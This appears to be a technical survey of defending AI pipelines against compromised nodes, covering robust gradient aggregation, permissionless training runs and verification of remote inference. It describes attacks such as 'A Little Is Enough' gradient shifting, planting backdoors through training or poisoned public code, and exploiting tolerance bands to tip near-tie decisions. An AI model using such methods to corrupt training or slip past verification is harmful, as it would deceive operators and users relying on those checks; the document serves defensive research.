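| An operating system or library | An unpatched flaw | Run different products on different nodes |
| The program that checks releases | A coding error that lets a bad file pass | Have separate teams write it |
| A test server | A false report | Have each node run its own tests |
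| The tool in which approvers read requests | An altered display | Show the request on a device that also holds the key |
| A building or cloud provider | A fire, or a break-in at the provider | Spread the nodes over several sites or providers |

Costs vary widely. According to Obelheiro and colleagues, ready-made components probably give the best return, because several suppliers already sell products that meet the same standard. Separate sites protect against fire and flood, and also against smaller accidents. One of the researchers once saw a server lose its disk after a cockroach laid eggs on the controller. Separate sites are expensive to build, but many organisations already have them and can give each one its own administrators.

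Writing several versions of the application costs the most. Obelheiro and colleagues cite studies that put each further version at 70% to 80% of the cost of the first, since all versions can share the same requirements and many of the same tests. Four versions would cost 3.1 to 3.4 times as much as one. But a mistake in the shared requirements will appear in every version.

A company needs at least four variants to survive any single flaw of this kind. If it runs n nodes on three operating systems, at least one system runs on a third of the nodes or more. A fault budget of f requires n to be at least 3f + 1, so a third of the nodes is always more than f, and a flaw in that system exceeds the budget. This is the three-generals problem with operating systems in place of generals, and adding nodes does not solve it. The company needs a fourth operating system, and possibly more, with no more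 than f nodes on each. The same arithmetic applies to administrators and cloud providers.

If the company only needs to prevent bad releases, two operating systems on two nodes each are enough under the three-signature rule.

Variety also adds work, because staff must learn and patch four systems instead of one. It makes an attacker more likely to break into at least one system, though less likely to break into all of them. Correct versions may also disagree. In a trial before Knight and Leveson's experiment, small rounding differences made correct programs appear to fail, so they gave every student the same function for comparing numbers. Such a function keeps the versions consistent, but an error in it would affect them all.

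Language models have made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program from one specification, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, notes that people have begun to use them for this. The versions are only as independent as the models that write them, and Chen found programming problems that all 18 models he tried failed to solve. A company that has four models write its release checker could repeat Knight and Leveson's test on a small scale by running the four programs on the same large set of files and counting how often two of them wrongly accept the same file.

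## Combining updates from untrusted workers in distributed training

The release nodes can vote because honest nodes that examine the same file reach the same answer, but honest training workers produce different results because each processes different data. In data-parallel training, every worker holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own batch of examples. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, showing how a small change to that parameter would affect the model's error. An aggregator averages the gradients, adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error, and sends out the result for the next round. Federated learning works similarly, but the workers are often phones or hospitals that keep their data to themselves. Each trains its copy for several steps and sends only the total change, called a model update.

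Honest workers train on different examples, so they send different updates. A rule that requires matching replies, like the one PBFT's clients use, would therefore never produce a result. An operator could still use voting by giving each batch to three workers, but this would triple the computation. Robust aggregation instead allows honest updates to vary and limits how far a few false ones can move the result.

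### One parameter and five workers

Suppose five workers each report a value for a single parameter. Four are honest and report 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 1.0. An attacker controls the fifth. The table shows what three aggregation rules produce if the fifth worker reports −100, and if it reports 0.9.

| Rule | Fifth worker reports −100 | Fifth worker reports 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −19.2 | 0.98 |
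| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest reports | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The mean fails badly in the first case. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that every fixed weighted sum of the reports has the same weakness. One compromised worker with access to the other reports can set the result to any value. Here, it could make the mean zero by sending −4.0, which cancels the honest total.

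The median and the trimmed mean ignore the size of an extreme report. For a model with millions of parameters, the aggregator applies either rule to each parameter separately. Dong Yin and three colleagues worked out the theory of both in 2018. Fewer than half the workers may be compromised, and the trimmed mean must drop at least as many reports from each end as there are compromised workers. Let n be the number of workers, f the number compromised and N the number of examples each worker holds. For well-behaved training problems, they showed that the trimmed mean leaves an error of the order of

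f/(n√N) + 1/√(nN),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which would remain even if everyone were honest. The first is the cost of the attack. If a tenth of the workers are compromised and each worker has 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.001 whether there are 100 workers or 10,000. Adding workers shrinks only the second term. Yin and colleagues also proved that no other rule can do better than this order of error. Their results assume that all honest workers draw their examples from the same source.

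### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which compares whole updates instead of separate parameters:

1. For each update, the aggregator calculates the squared distance to every other update.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances to get the update's score.
3. It adopts the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

With five workers and one compromised, Krum scores each report against its two nearest neighbours. The reports of 1.0 each score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and −100 scores more than 20,000, so Krum returns 1.0. The Multi-Krum variant averages several low-scoring updates, which *PIRATE* (2019) describes as a way to speed up training.

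Krum needs at least 2f + 3 workers. When f is greater than two, this is fewer than the 3f + 1 nodes that agreement requires, because a single aggregator receives all the reports and honest nodes don't have to agree about what arrived. Krum's guarantee also requires the random differences between honest gradients, multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f, to be smaller than the true gradient. Near the end of training, the true gradient approaches zero while the random differences remain, so this condition eventually fails.

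Distance is also a crude measure when a model has many parameters. If two honest updates typically differ by 0.1 in each of a million parameters, the distance between them is about 100. An attacker could copy an honest update, change one parameter by 100, and still be no farther from it than another honest update would be. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault described this weakness in 2018 and proposed Bulyan, which uses a rule such as Krum to select a set of updates and then trims each parameter's values within that set. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers to tolerate f compromised ones.

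### Small changes that stay within normal variation

An attacker gains nothing by sending −100 rather than 0.9 to a trimmed mean. Both reports produce 0.97, a bias of about 0.03, but 0.9 looks exactly like an honest worker's report. If the attacker sends 0.9, the plain mean is 0.98, which is closer to the honest average. Krum can do worse than either method. The two reports of 0.9 lower each other's scores and tie with 1.0 for the lowest score, so Krum may select 0.9 as its result.

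A bias of 0.03 is small compared with an honest average of 1.0, but a bias of that size can reverse an update later in training, when the honest average is closer to zero. Suppose the honest reports are 0.02, 0.12, −0.08 and 0.02, which average 0.02. If the attacker reports −0.08, the trimmed mean is about −0.013, and the parameter moves in the wrong direction. Honest errors tend to cancel over many rounds, but the attacker can bias every round in the same direction.

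Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg turned this observation into an attack in their 2019 paper *A Little Is Enough*. The compromised workers compute honest gradients on their own data and use them to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter's gradient, so the attacker doesn't need to see the honest workers' updates. They then all report the same value for each parameter, shifted from the estimated mean by a chosen number of standard deviations.

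The number of compromised workers determines how large the shift can be. Suppose the aggregator uses the median, and an attacker who controls 24 of 50 workers wants to lower it. The attacker needs two honest workers to report values at least as low as its own, so that 26 of the 50 reports are at or below its value. If honest reports follow a normal distribution, about two of the 26 honest workers will report values more than 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, so the attacker can shift the median to about that point by reporting that value.

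Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers protected by Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. They reported that compromising about a fifth of the workers was enough to reduce accuracy by 50% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. They also used the method to plant backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a trigger. The backdoored models kept their accuracy on ordinary pictures.

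This second result is more troubling for an operator, because a model that stops learning is easier to notice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already shown that, under plain averaging, one participant could plant a backdoor in a single round by enlarging its update enough to replace the shared model. Limiting the size of updates blocks this single-round attack, but an attacker can still spread a backdoor over many small updates, and an accuracy test will not detect it unless the test data includes the trigger.

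### Honest workers with different data

Robust aggregation treats unusual reports as suspicious, but a worker may send an unusual report because its data is unusual. Suppose four workers train on English text and report an update of 1 for some parameter, while a fifth trains on Finnish text and reports 6. The mean is 2, but the median is 1, so the Finnish data has no influence on this parameter, and the model may never learn Finnish well. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) makes the same point about groups of language models, where an honest specialist can be an outlier because it saw information that the others did not.

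No rule can remove this problem completely, for a reason that resembles Lieutenant 1's dilemma. Two different situations would produce the reports 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6:

- The fifth worker is compromised, and the correct answer is the honest average of 1.
- All five workers are honest, and the correct answer is 2.

The aggregator receives the same numbers in both situations, so it must return the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a general version of this limit, in which the unavoidable error grows with the share of compromised workers and with the differences between honest workers' data. The limit weakens if the model is large enough to fit everyone's data at once, because the honest gradients then all approach zero.

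### Using history, groups and trusted data

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi answered the small-changes attack in 2021 by having the aggregator take account of earlier rounds. They showed that a rule which looks only at the current round can fail, however many rounds it runs, because the attacker's bias never looks unusual on any one occasion. In their method, each worker sends its momentum, a running average of its gradients, such as

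new momentum = 0.9 × old momentum + 0.1 × current gradient.

This average reduces independent random noise by a factor of about 4.4. Honest workers' reports therefore move closer together, so an attacker's report can't deviate as far without standing out. The aggregator also clips any report that lies more than a fixed distance from the previous result, moving it back to that distance.

Momentum requires workers to take part for many rounds, so it suits a data centre better than a network of phones that each appear once. It also assumes that the noise in honest workers' updates averages out over time, but differences persist when workers hold different kinds of data, such as English and Finnish. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing for that case. The aggregator randomly groups the workers, averages the updates within each group, and applies a robust rule to the group averages. With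 groups of two, the averages vary less than the individual updates, and the rule is less likely to discard a minority's data.

Bucketing lowers the fraction of compromised workers that the aggregator can tolerate. If the attacker controls two of 12 workers, one-sixth are compromised. After the aggregator averages the workers' updates in six pairs, the attacker may have influenced two of the six averages, or one-third. Larger groups further reduce the differences between honest averages but leave fewer averages free of the attacker's influence, so bucketing relies on the attacker controlling well under half the workers.

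The aggregator can also compare workers' updates with one it computes from its own data. FLTrust (2021) does this with a small clean dataset and gives less weight to updates that point in a different direction. This can work even when most workers are compromised, but it depends on the dataset being clean and representative. A backdoor may still get through if its trigger does not occur in that dataset.

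### Poisoned data on honest workers

An attacker may be able to corrupt a model through its training data, without controlling a worker. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, from which the language model DeepSeek R1 learned a way around its safety rules. Every machine in such a training run can be working correctly, computing accurate gradients from bad examples.

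A compromised worker can send any list of numbers, including one that no training example would produce. Poisoned data gives the attacker less freedom in a single round, because honest workers still compute their updates from the examples. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi showed in 2025 that an attacker can regain some of that freedom by working backwards from a harmful gradient to data that produces a similar one. Poisoned data can also reach every worker. If they all draw from the same contaminated collection, most honest updates will reflect the contamination, and a median or trimmed mean will preserve it.

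The fault budget therefore does not cover this case, because it counts only compromised workers. An operator may correctly assume that no more than two of 20 workers are compromised, yet all 20 may learn the same backdoor from the shared dataset. The dataset is a common cause of failure, like the monitoring feed that misled three reviewers at once. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones, so scale alone offers no protection.

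### The aggregator is also a node

These rules protect the model from the workers but not from the aggregator. The aggregator can ignore the updates and publish any model, so an attacker would rather control that one machine than a third of the workers.

The operator can replicate the aggregator on several machines that receive the same signed updates and apply the same rule. If at most f of these machines are compromised, workers can accept a result that f + 1 of them report. The replicas must first agree on which updates arrived in time, which may need an ordering protocol like PBFT. They must also add numbers in the same order, because rounding can make the sum depend on the order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but subtracting 10¹⁶ from itself before adding 1 gives 1.

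An auditor can also check a plain sum by asking each worker for a single number, however large the model is. Suppose two workers send the updates (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the aggregator publishes their sum as (4, 6). The auditor then picks random multipliers, say 5 and 7, and asks each worker to apply them to its own update. Worker 1 answers 5 × 1 + 7 × 2 = 19, and worker 2 answers 5 × 3 + 7 × 4 = 43, for a total of 62. The published sum gives the same total, 5 × 4 + 7 × 6 = 62. If the aggregator had published (5, 6), the auditor would get 67 and know that something was wrong. The auditor must choose the multipliers after the aggregator has published the sum. Even then, a compromised worker could help the aggregator by adjusting its answer. The test does not work for medians or Krum, which are not sums.

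An update can reveal details of the data behind it, so some federated systems hide individual updates and let the aggregator see only their total. This conflicts with robust rules, which need to compare the individual updates. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) and *Giskard* (2026) are attempts to provide both privacy and robustness.

### Training runs open to outsiders

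Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on computers owned by volunteers or paid strangers. These runs show which defences engineers choose when they need to finish training a real model.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register without approval, and the system paid participants in cryptocurrency according to the value of their updates. Its defence, Gauntlet, uses validator nodes to score participants. A validator measures the model's error on some random text, applies one participant's update, and measures the error again. It also checks whether the update helps more on text assigned to that participant than on other text, which exposes participants who copy someone else's work. Gauntlet then scales the updates from the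 15 highest-scoring participants to the same size and averages them.

This resembles FLTrust more than Krum, because the validator judges each update by its effect on data the validator chose. Lidin and colleagues decided against more elaborate robust rules because many of them add significant overhead or slow training. They report that scaling greatly reduced the influence of faulty participants, but give no figures for a deliberate attack. They also acknowledge two remaining risks. The first is malicious behaviour that the scores don't detect. A backdoor that leaves the model's error on ordinary text unchanged would be an example. The second is a single bad update that arrives before the participant's score has fallen. This risk is more than theoretical, because the validators compared only five participants per round, so most of the 15 updates in any average must have been included because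 of earlier scores.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports later using the same method to train a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Anyone with at least eight high-end Nvidia B200 processors could join without approval, and at least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run. In an average round, 24.4 participants submitted updates and the validator accepted 16.9 updates. The rejected updates include slow and faulty ones as well as suspicious ones, so the difference does not measure how many attacks took place or how many the validator missed. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size trained in a data centre. The comparison shows that the selection process did not ruin the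 model, but gives little evidence about hidden behaviours.

Covenant-72B partly solves the problem of relying on a single aggregator. Participants upload their updates to online storage, and each downloads the selected ones and calculates the average itself. A wrong average on one machine therefore affects only that machine. But participants get the list of selected updates from the validator. If an attacker controlled the validator and listed only its own updates, every honest participant would compute the same bad average. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the list came from the single validator with the largest financial deposit. The designers described this as a simplification that they could later decentralise.

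*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in which Pluralis Research trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, with help from 330 outside machines. *Agora* calls the run permissionless, but a single server, the Authorizer, decided who could join. It required a minimum of memory and network speed, checked that each machine ran an unmodified copy of the software, and issued short-lived credentials that the other machines could verify. It allowed about 60 outside machines at a time. Of 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 208 got in at least once. Lack of space caused 89% of the rejections, while outdated or modified software, unreachable machines and invalid access tokens together caused less than 0.5%.

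The system largely trusted any machine that got past the Authorizer. Agora combines the workers' parameters by a weighted mean, the kind of rule that Blanchard and colleagues proved one compromised worker can control. The weight depends on how many examples a worker has processed, and in the published algorithm the worker reports that number itself. An attacker who got a modified program past the Authorizer could therefore send false parameters and exaggerate their weight. Pluralis limited the possible damage by keeping the first and last parts of the model on its own machines. Only Pluralis's machines calculated the averages, although each was solely responsible for its own slice of the parameters. Avraham and colleagues tested what happens when machines disconnect or fall behind, and the run recovered well, but those failures present a different problem from a machine that stays connected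 and sends false parameters.

The table includes two earlier runs that Lidin and colleagues use for comparison. Both admitted only approved participants.

| Run | Parameters | Who could contribute | Main protection against bad updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet's first run | 1.2 billion | Anyone | Scoring, selection and equal scaling |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone with the hardware | Scoring, selection and scaling to the median size |
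| Agora | 8.6 billion | Machines the Authorizer admitted | Admission control |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved participants | Admission control |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | Approved participants | Admission control |

Admission control is a perimeter defence, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who later takes over an approved participant's machine. Gauntlet comes closer to structural security because it keeps evaluating participants after they join. However, it has no proven limit on how many faulty participants it can tolerate, and one attacker who registered under many names could hold several of the 15 places.

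In all three open runs, workers train on portions of a shared body of text. Their honest updates should therefore resemble one another more than in federated learning, where workers train on private data, so an outlier is a stronger sign that something is wrong. However, anyone who can alter the shared text can affect every worker.

### Models split between workers

Agora's outside machines are too small to hold the whole model, so each holds only a few of its layers. In this arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, the first group of workers processes some text and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to a group that holds the next layers, and gradients travel back. Robust averaging can protect the parameters that workers in the same group share, but a false activation goes straight to the next worker without any averaging.

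In *SENTINEL*, another Pluralis project, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage this can do. They trained a model with 600 million parameters on 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. The model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 3.82 without an attack. It rose to 11.76 when the malicious workers replaced their activations with zeros, and to about 7.7 under an attack modelled on the one by Baruch and colleagues.

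SENTINEL places trusted verifier nodes between the groups. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients it receives, and flags a worker whose values differ too much from that average. This caught the zeros within about seven steps and kept the loss at 3.81. It also stopped the Baruch-style attack on activations. When the verifiers compared workers only with the current round's average, 77% of the workers they flagged in one test were honest, and the loss reached 6.25. This supports Karimireddy and colleagues' argument for using history.

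Attacks on gradients were harder to catch. When workers reversed the sign of a random 1% of the values, SENTINEL detected none of these workers, and the loss was 3.99. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider the effect of undetected attacks limited, and prove that it stays within a bound set by the detection threshold. But a loss 0.17 higher means the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability on average, which a company paying for a large training run would notice.

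The method requires an honest majority in every group, trustworthy first and last layers, and a starting period in which all workers are honest. It also tolerates only limited coordination among malicious workers. In one test, false alarms rose significantly once more than 60% of them acted together. The verifiers must be honest too, so using them increases the number of machines whose compromise would defeat the design.

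Dolatabadi and colleagues also replaced ordinary averaging with Krum and Bulyan in some runs, and found that this made no significant difference to training. Those attackers falsified the signals between groups and did not attack the averaging step, so the experiment shows that the two defences can work together, but not how well Krum or Bulyan would protect a language model from workers that send false updates.

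## Checking the computation of a node that is not trusted

Robust aggregation limits how far a false update can move a model, but it doesn't check whether a worker did the computation it claims. Users of a remote inference server face a similar problem, because a release certificate cannot stop a compromised server from running a different model. They have only a prompt and an answer, and need evidence that the stated model produced the answer from the prompt.

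Mismatches happen even when nobody has broken in. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave outputs statistically incompatible with the vendor's reference weights. Providers can save money by substituting a smaller model or storing the weights with fewer bits (quantization). Some mismatches come from bugs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fault in Anthropic's inference service that kept the model from choosing its most likely next tokens and went undetected for weeks.

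### Replicated execution

The simplest check is to send the same request to several machines and accept the answer that most of them return. This works only if the honest machines return identical answers, but language models often give different answers to the same request.

The cause is that rounding in a floating-point sum depends on the order of addition, which can also make replicated aggregators disagree. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many threads, and the split can depend on the chip, the software version and the number of other requests being processed. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one is chosen. Every later token is then computed from different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test that ran one prompt 1,000 times through Qwen3-235B on the same software, always taking the highest-scoring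 token, and got 80 different outputs.

Replicas also need identical weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that the conversion tool llama.cpp can produce different quantized weights from the same original model, depending on compiler settings. None of the 198 published files it examined came with a record of the compiler, processor architecture and floating-point settings. The company should sign and distribute the quantized file, because nodes that each convert the original might end up with different weights.

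### Reproducible arithmetic

One remedy is to make every machine add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library called RepOps that does this for the operations in Llama models. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a sum of products. RepOps calculates the entries in parallel, since they don't affect one another, but adds the products within each entry in a fixed order.

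Fixing the order leaves some of the processor idle. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia A100, inference took 98% longer than with the standard software and fine-tuning took 126% longer. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the increases were 58% and 67% on a similar card, and 218% and 374% on the smaller T4. RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per copy of the program, whereas operators usually run large models at lower precision on many GPUs.

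Exact comparison is easier if every replica has the same hardware and software. Karvonen and colleagues note that special routines can then remove much of the variation, so a verifier can rerun the model once and check for equality. But identical machines share their flaws, so the operator has to choose between replicas that are easy to compare and replicas that fail for separate reasons, unless it accepts the overhead of something like RepOps.

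### Tolerance bands

The alternative is to accept results that differ by no more than honest machines' results differ from each other. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a tolerance for each operation in a model and compares two ways of choosing its size.

One method estimates rounding error from theory. For a sum of n numbers, the worst-case error grows roughly in proportion to n, because every rounding might go in the same direction. Roundings usually cancel in part, and the error then grows with the square root of n. Yao and colleagues use a statistical bound of about 4√n rounding units, which holds with at least 99.93% confidence. For 10,000 numbers, the worst-case bound is 10,000 units and the statistical bound is 400.

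The other way is to measure the differences. Yao and colleagues ran each model on several types of GPU, recorded the largest difference for each operation, and multiplied it by three as a safety margin. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

They then attacked the model themselves, making small changes after many operations to push it towards a chosen wrong answer while keeping each change inside its band. The table shows how often this worked. The ranges cover targets from the easiest fifth to the hardest fifth.

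| Type of band | BERT-large (classifies text) | ResNet-152 (classifies images) | Qwen3-8B (predicts the next token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rounding | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |
| Statistical rounding | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured errors, even with bands three times looser | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured bands also raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. The zeros in the last row are less reassuring than they look, because each attack aimed at a token or class picked at random from its fifth. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens, so the attacks would rarely have aimed at the runner-up, which is the easiest to promote.

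Suppose a model reviews a release and scores "approve" at 8.000 and "reject" at 8.004, and the band allows each score to vary by 0.01. A compromised server can report a rounded score of 8.003 for both words and pick either, or it can raise "approve" to 8.005. The checker cannot call this fraud, because an honest machine might have reported the same scores. An attacker can decide close cases this way, so a designer who uses a model's answer to authorise an action should treat a near-tie as a refusal.

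Bands can also apply to finished text. In Token-DiFR, one of two methods that Karvonen and colleagues propose, the provider and the verifier share the random seed that the model uses to choose among likely tokens. The verifier runs the prompt and the reply through its own copy of the model and calculates, at each position, how far the provider's token fell short of the one the verifier would have chosen. Honest machines agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Within 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit quantized models from honest ones almost perfectly. It worked less well when the honest machines varied. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on two types of GPU, it could not easily tell a small change in the randomness setting from ordinary differences between the GPUs.

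Token-DiFR averages over many tokens and caps the influence of each, so it is better suited to catching a provider that uses the wrong model throughout than an attacker who changes one decisive word. Karvonen and colleagues' method for comparing the model's activations detects 4-bit quantization from only two tokens, and *VeriLLM* (2025) found that activations differ far less between an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090 than between a full and a quantized model. But an attacker can write any text, feed it through the correct model and report the genuine activations, and a check that compares activations will pass even though the model never generated the text.

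### Refereed delegation

If two machines return different answers, a referee has to decide which is right. Rerunning the whole task would settle this, but the client usually lacks the computing power to do so. Refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed for ordinary programs, reduces the referee's work to checking a single step.

Suppose the task has a million steps. Each machine records a hash of its complete state after every step and commits to the list by sending the root of a Merkle tree. The machines agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one.

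1. The referee asks both machines for their hash after step 500,000.
2. If the hashes match, the dispute lies in the second half. If they differ, it lies in the first half.
3. The referee asks for the hash in the middle of the disputed half, and continues halving.
4. After about 20 rounds, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, one step remains. The machines agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.
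5. The referee obtains the data for that step, checks it against the agreed hash, runs the step and rejects the machine whose result is wrong.

A dishonest machine can give false answers in any round, but the referee will catch it in the last one, because a machine that starts from the correct state and finishes with a false one must claim at least one step that the referee can show to be wrong.

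Verde adapts this to machine learning by searching first for the disputed training step and then for the disputed operation within it, such as one matrix multiplication. Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operation takes a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Hashing a large model after every step would be slow, so the machines save only some checkpoints and rerun the disputed stretch of training. They repeat less than 6% of the training with 20 checkpoints per level and less than 1.1% with 100, but at 100 the checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model take up several terabytes.

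The result is correct if at least one of the machines is honest. Tolerating f compromised machines therefore takes f + 1 machines, compared with 2f + 1 for a majority vote. If all of them are compromised or share a software bug, they can return the same false answer, and no dispute begins. Arun and colleagues therefore call for providers that are unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, which could happen if they rent from the same data centre.

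The referee must be honest too, and the method needs the machines' arithmetic to match exactly, or an honest machine could lose a dispute over a rounding difference. Running the 8-billion-parameter model on two machines under RepOps takes about four times the compute of an ordinary run (2 × 1.98).

TAO avoids most of this overhead by having only one machine do the work. Its result becomes final unless a challenger reruns the task and objects within a set period. Recording the evidence added 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B. But if nobody reruns the task, a false result stands. TAO also replaces exact comparison with its tolerance bands. When a disputed operation falls inside the theoretical band, a small committee reruns it and votes using the measured band, so the stricter check requires an honest majority on the committee. A party that misses a deadline loses the round, so an attacker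 can also win by delaying an honest challenger's messages.

### Random audits

A client can save more by checking only some results. Suppose it reruns a random 5% of them, and the node cannot tell in advance which ones. If each check is reliable, the chance of catching a node that falsifies k results is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Falsified results | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
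| 100 | 99.4% |

A verifier can process a finished reply all at once instead of generating it token by token, which Karvonen and colleagues say often gives three to five times the throughput. At that rate, auditing 5% of replies adds 1% to 2% to the total computation.

Audits backed by fines deter a provider that hopes to cheat repeatedly. If an undetected false result earns the provider €1, a fine of more than €19 makes cheating unprofitable on average at a 5% audit rate. The fine does not deter an intruder, because the owner of the hijacked machine pays it.

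The first row of the table applies to a single decision that nobody can undo. An attacker who needs one false review to delete a database, and can then disappear, succeeds 95% of the time. The chance of catching that one result equals the audit rate, so catching it with 99% probability means checking 99% of results before acting on them. The company could audit 5% of ordinary replies and every result that authorises a deletion, payment or release.

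Auditing 5% of a million monthly replies means 50,000 audits a month. TAO had no false alarms in 1,000 runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.3%, which would produce 150 accusations a month against honest machines.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A provider can instead publish a commitment to the model's weights, such as a Merkle root, and attach a cryptographic proof to each answer. The proof shows that the committed model gives that output for the given input. Anyone can check it without rerunning the model, holding the weights or trusting a second machine.

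Many of these systems use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a checker confirm the total of a huge table without adding up its entries. For example, the function f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y, where x and y are each 0 or 1, gives a table with the four entries 1, 2, 3 and 4. The provider claims that they add up to 10.

1. The provider adds the entries over y, leaves x open, and sends the formula 3 + 4x. The checker puts in 0 and 1, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they make 10.
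2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5. The formula gives 23, which becomes the new claim.
3. The provider sends the formula for x = 5 with y left open, 11 + y. At 0 and 1 this gives 11 and 12, which make 23.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 7, and gets 18. It confirms this one value, f(5, 7) = 18, against the provider's commitment.

A provider who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines meet in at most one point. Unless the checker's random number hits that point, the provider must defend another false claim in the next round, and the final comparison exposes the falsehood. A table with a million entries takes 20 rounds. Real systems choose the random numbers from a range so large that a lucky hit is practically impossible.

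Proofs use exact whole numbers, so the provider must replace the usual floating-point model with an integer version. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does this for models with about 30 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype meant to detect a routing service that swaps in a cheaper model or an attacker who tampers with the output. Its test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The FlashProve figures below come mainly from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

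| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Longest text proved | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proving time relative to running the model | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check it | 19 seconds on one processor core | 17 seconds on 24 threads |
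| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

The two slowdown figures have different baselines, since Solberg compares proving with his own integer software and Anthropic compares it with a widely used floating-point engine. Both are large improvements on earlier systems. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that proving a computation took at least 10,000 times the resources of running it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic says an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, which is expensive for casual chat but trivial for a decision to release a model.

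The delay may matter more than the price. FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests together, and at that rate a batch of 24 full windows takes nearly four minutes.

The integer model's outputs also differ from the standard model's. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the standard one at 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and school mathematics. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched FlashProve's integer model at every token. To offer exact proofs, a provider therefore has to serve the integer version instead of its usual model. The alternative is a looser matching rule, which again leaves an attacker some room to change the output undetected.

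FlashProve's default setting proves only one token per request, and an optional setting checks every token of the reply under the looser rule. FlashProve does not cover random sampling. Solberg points out that a truncated reply would pass as a complete one, whereas Sable also proves where the text should stop. Sable's proofs reveal some information about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model.

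Confidence in a proof also depends on the program that checks it. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to verify FlashProve's protocol, but Help Net Security notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the fast C++ checker all describe the same system. The two checkers agreed on every test proof.

### Proving samples of a computation

Proofs take less computation if the provider commits to the whole computation and then opens only randomly chosen parts. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to one run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by the older system zkLLM. Checking the sampled proof took 12 milliseconds. Because this method checks only a sample of the steps behind each answer, it misses a false step outside the sample.

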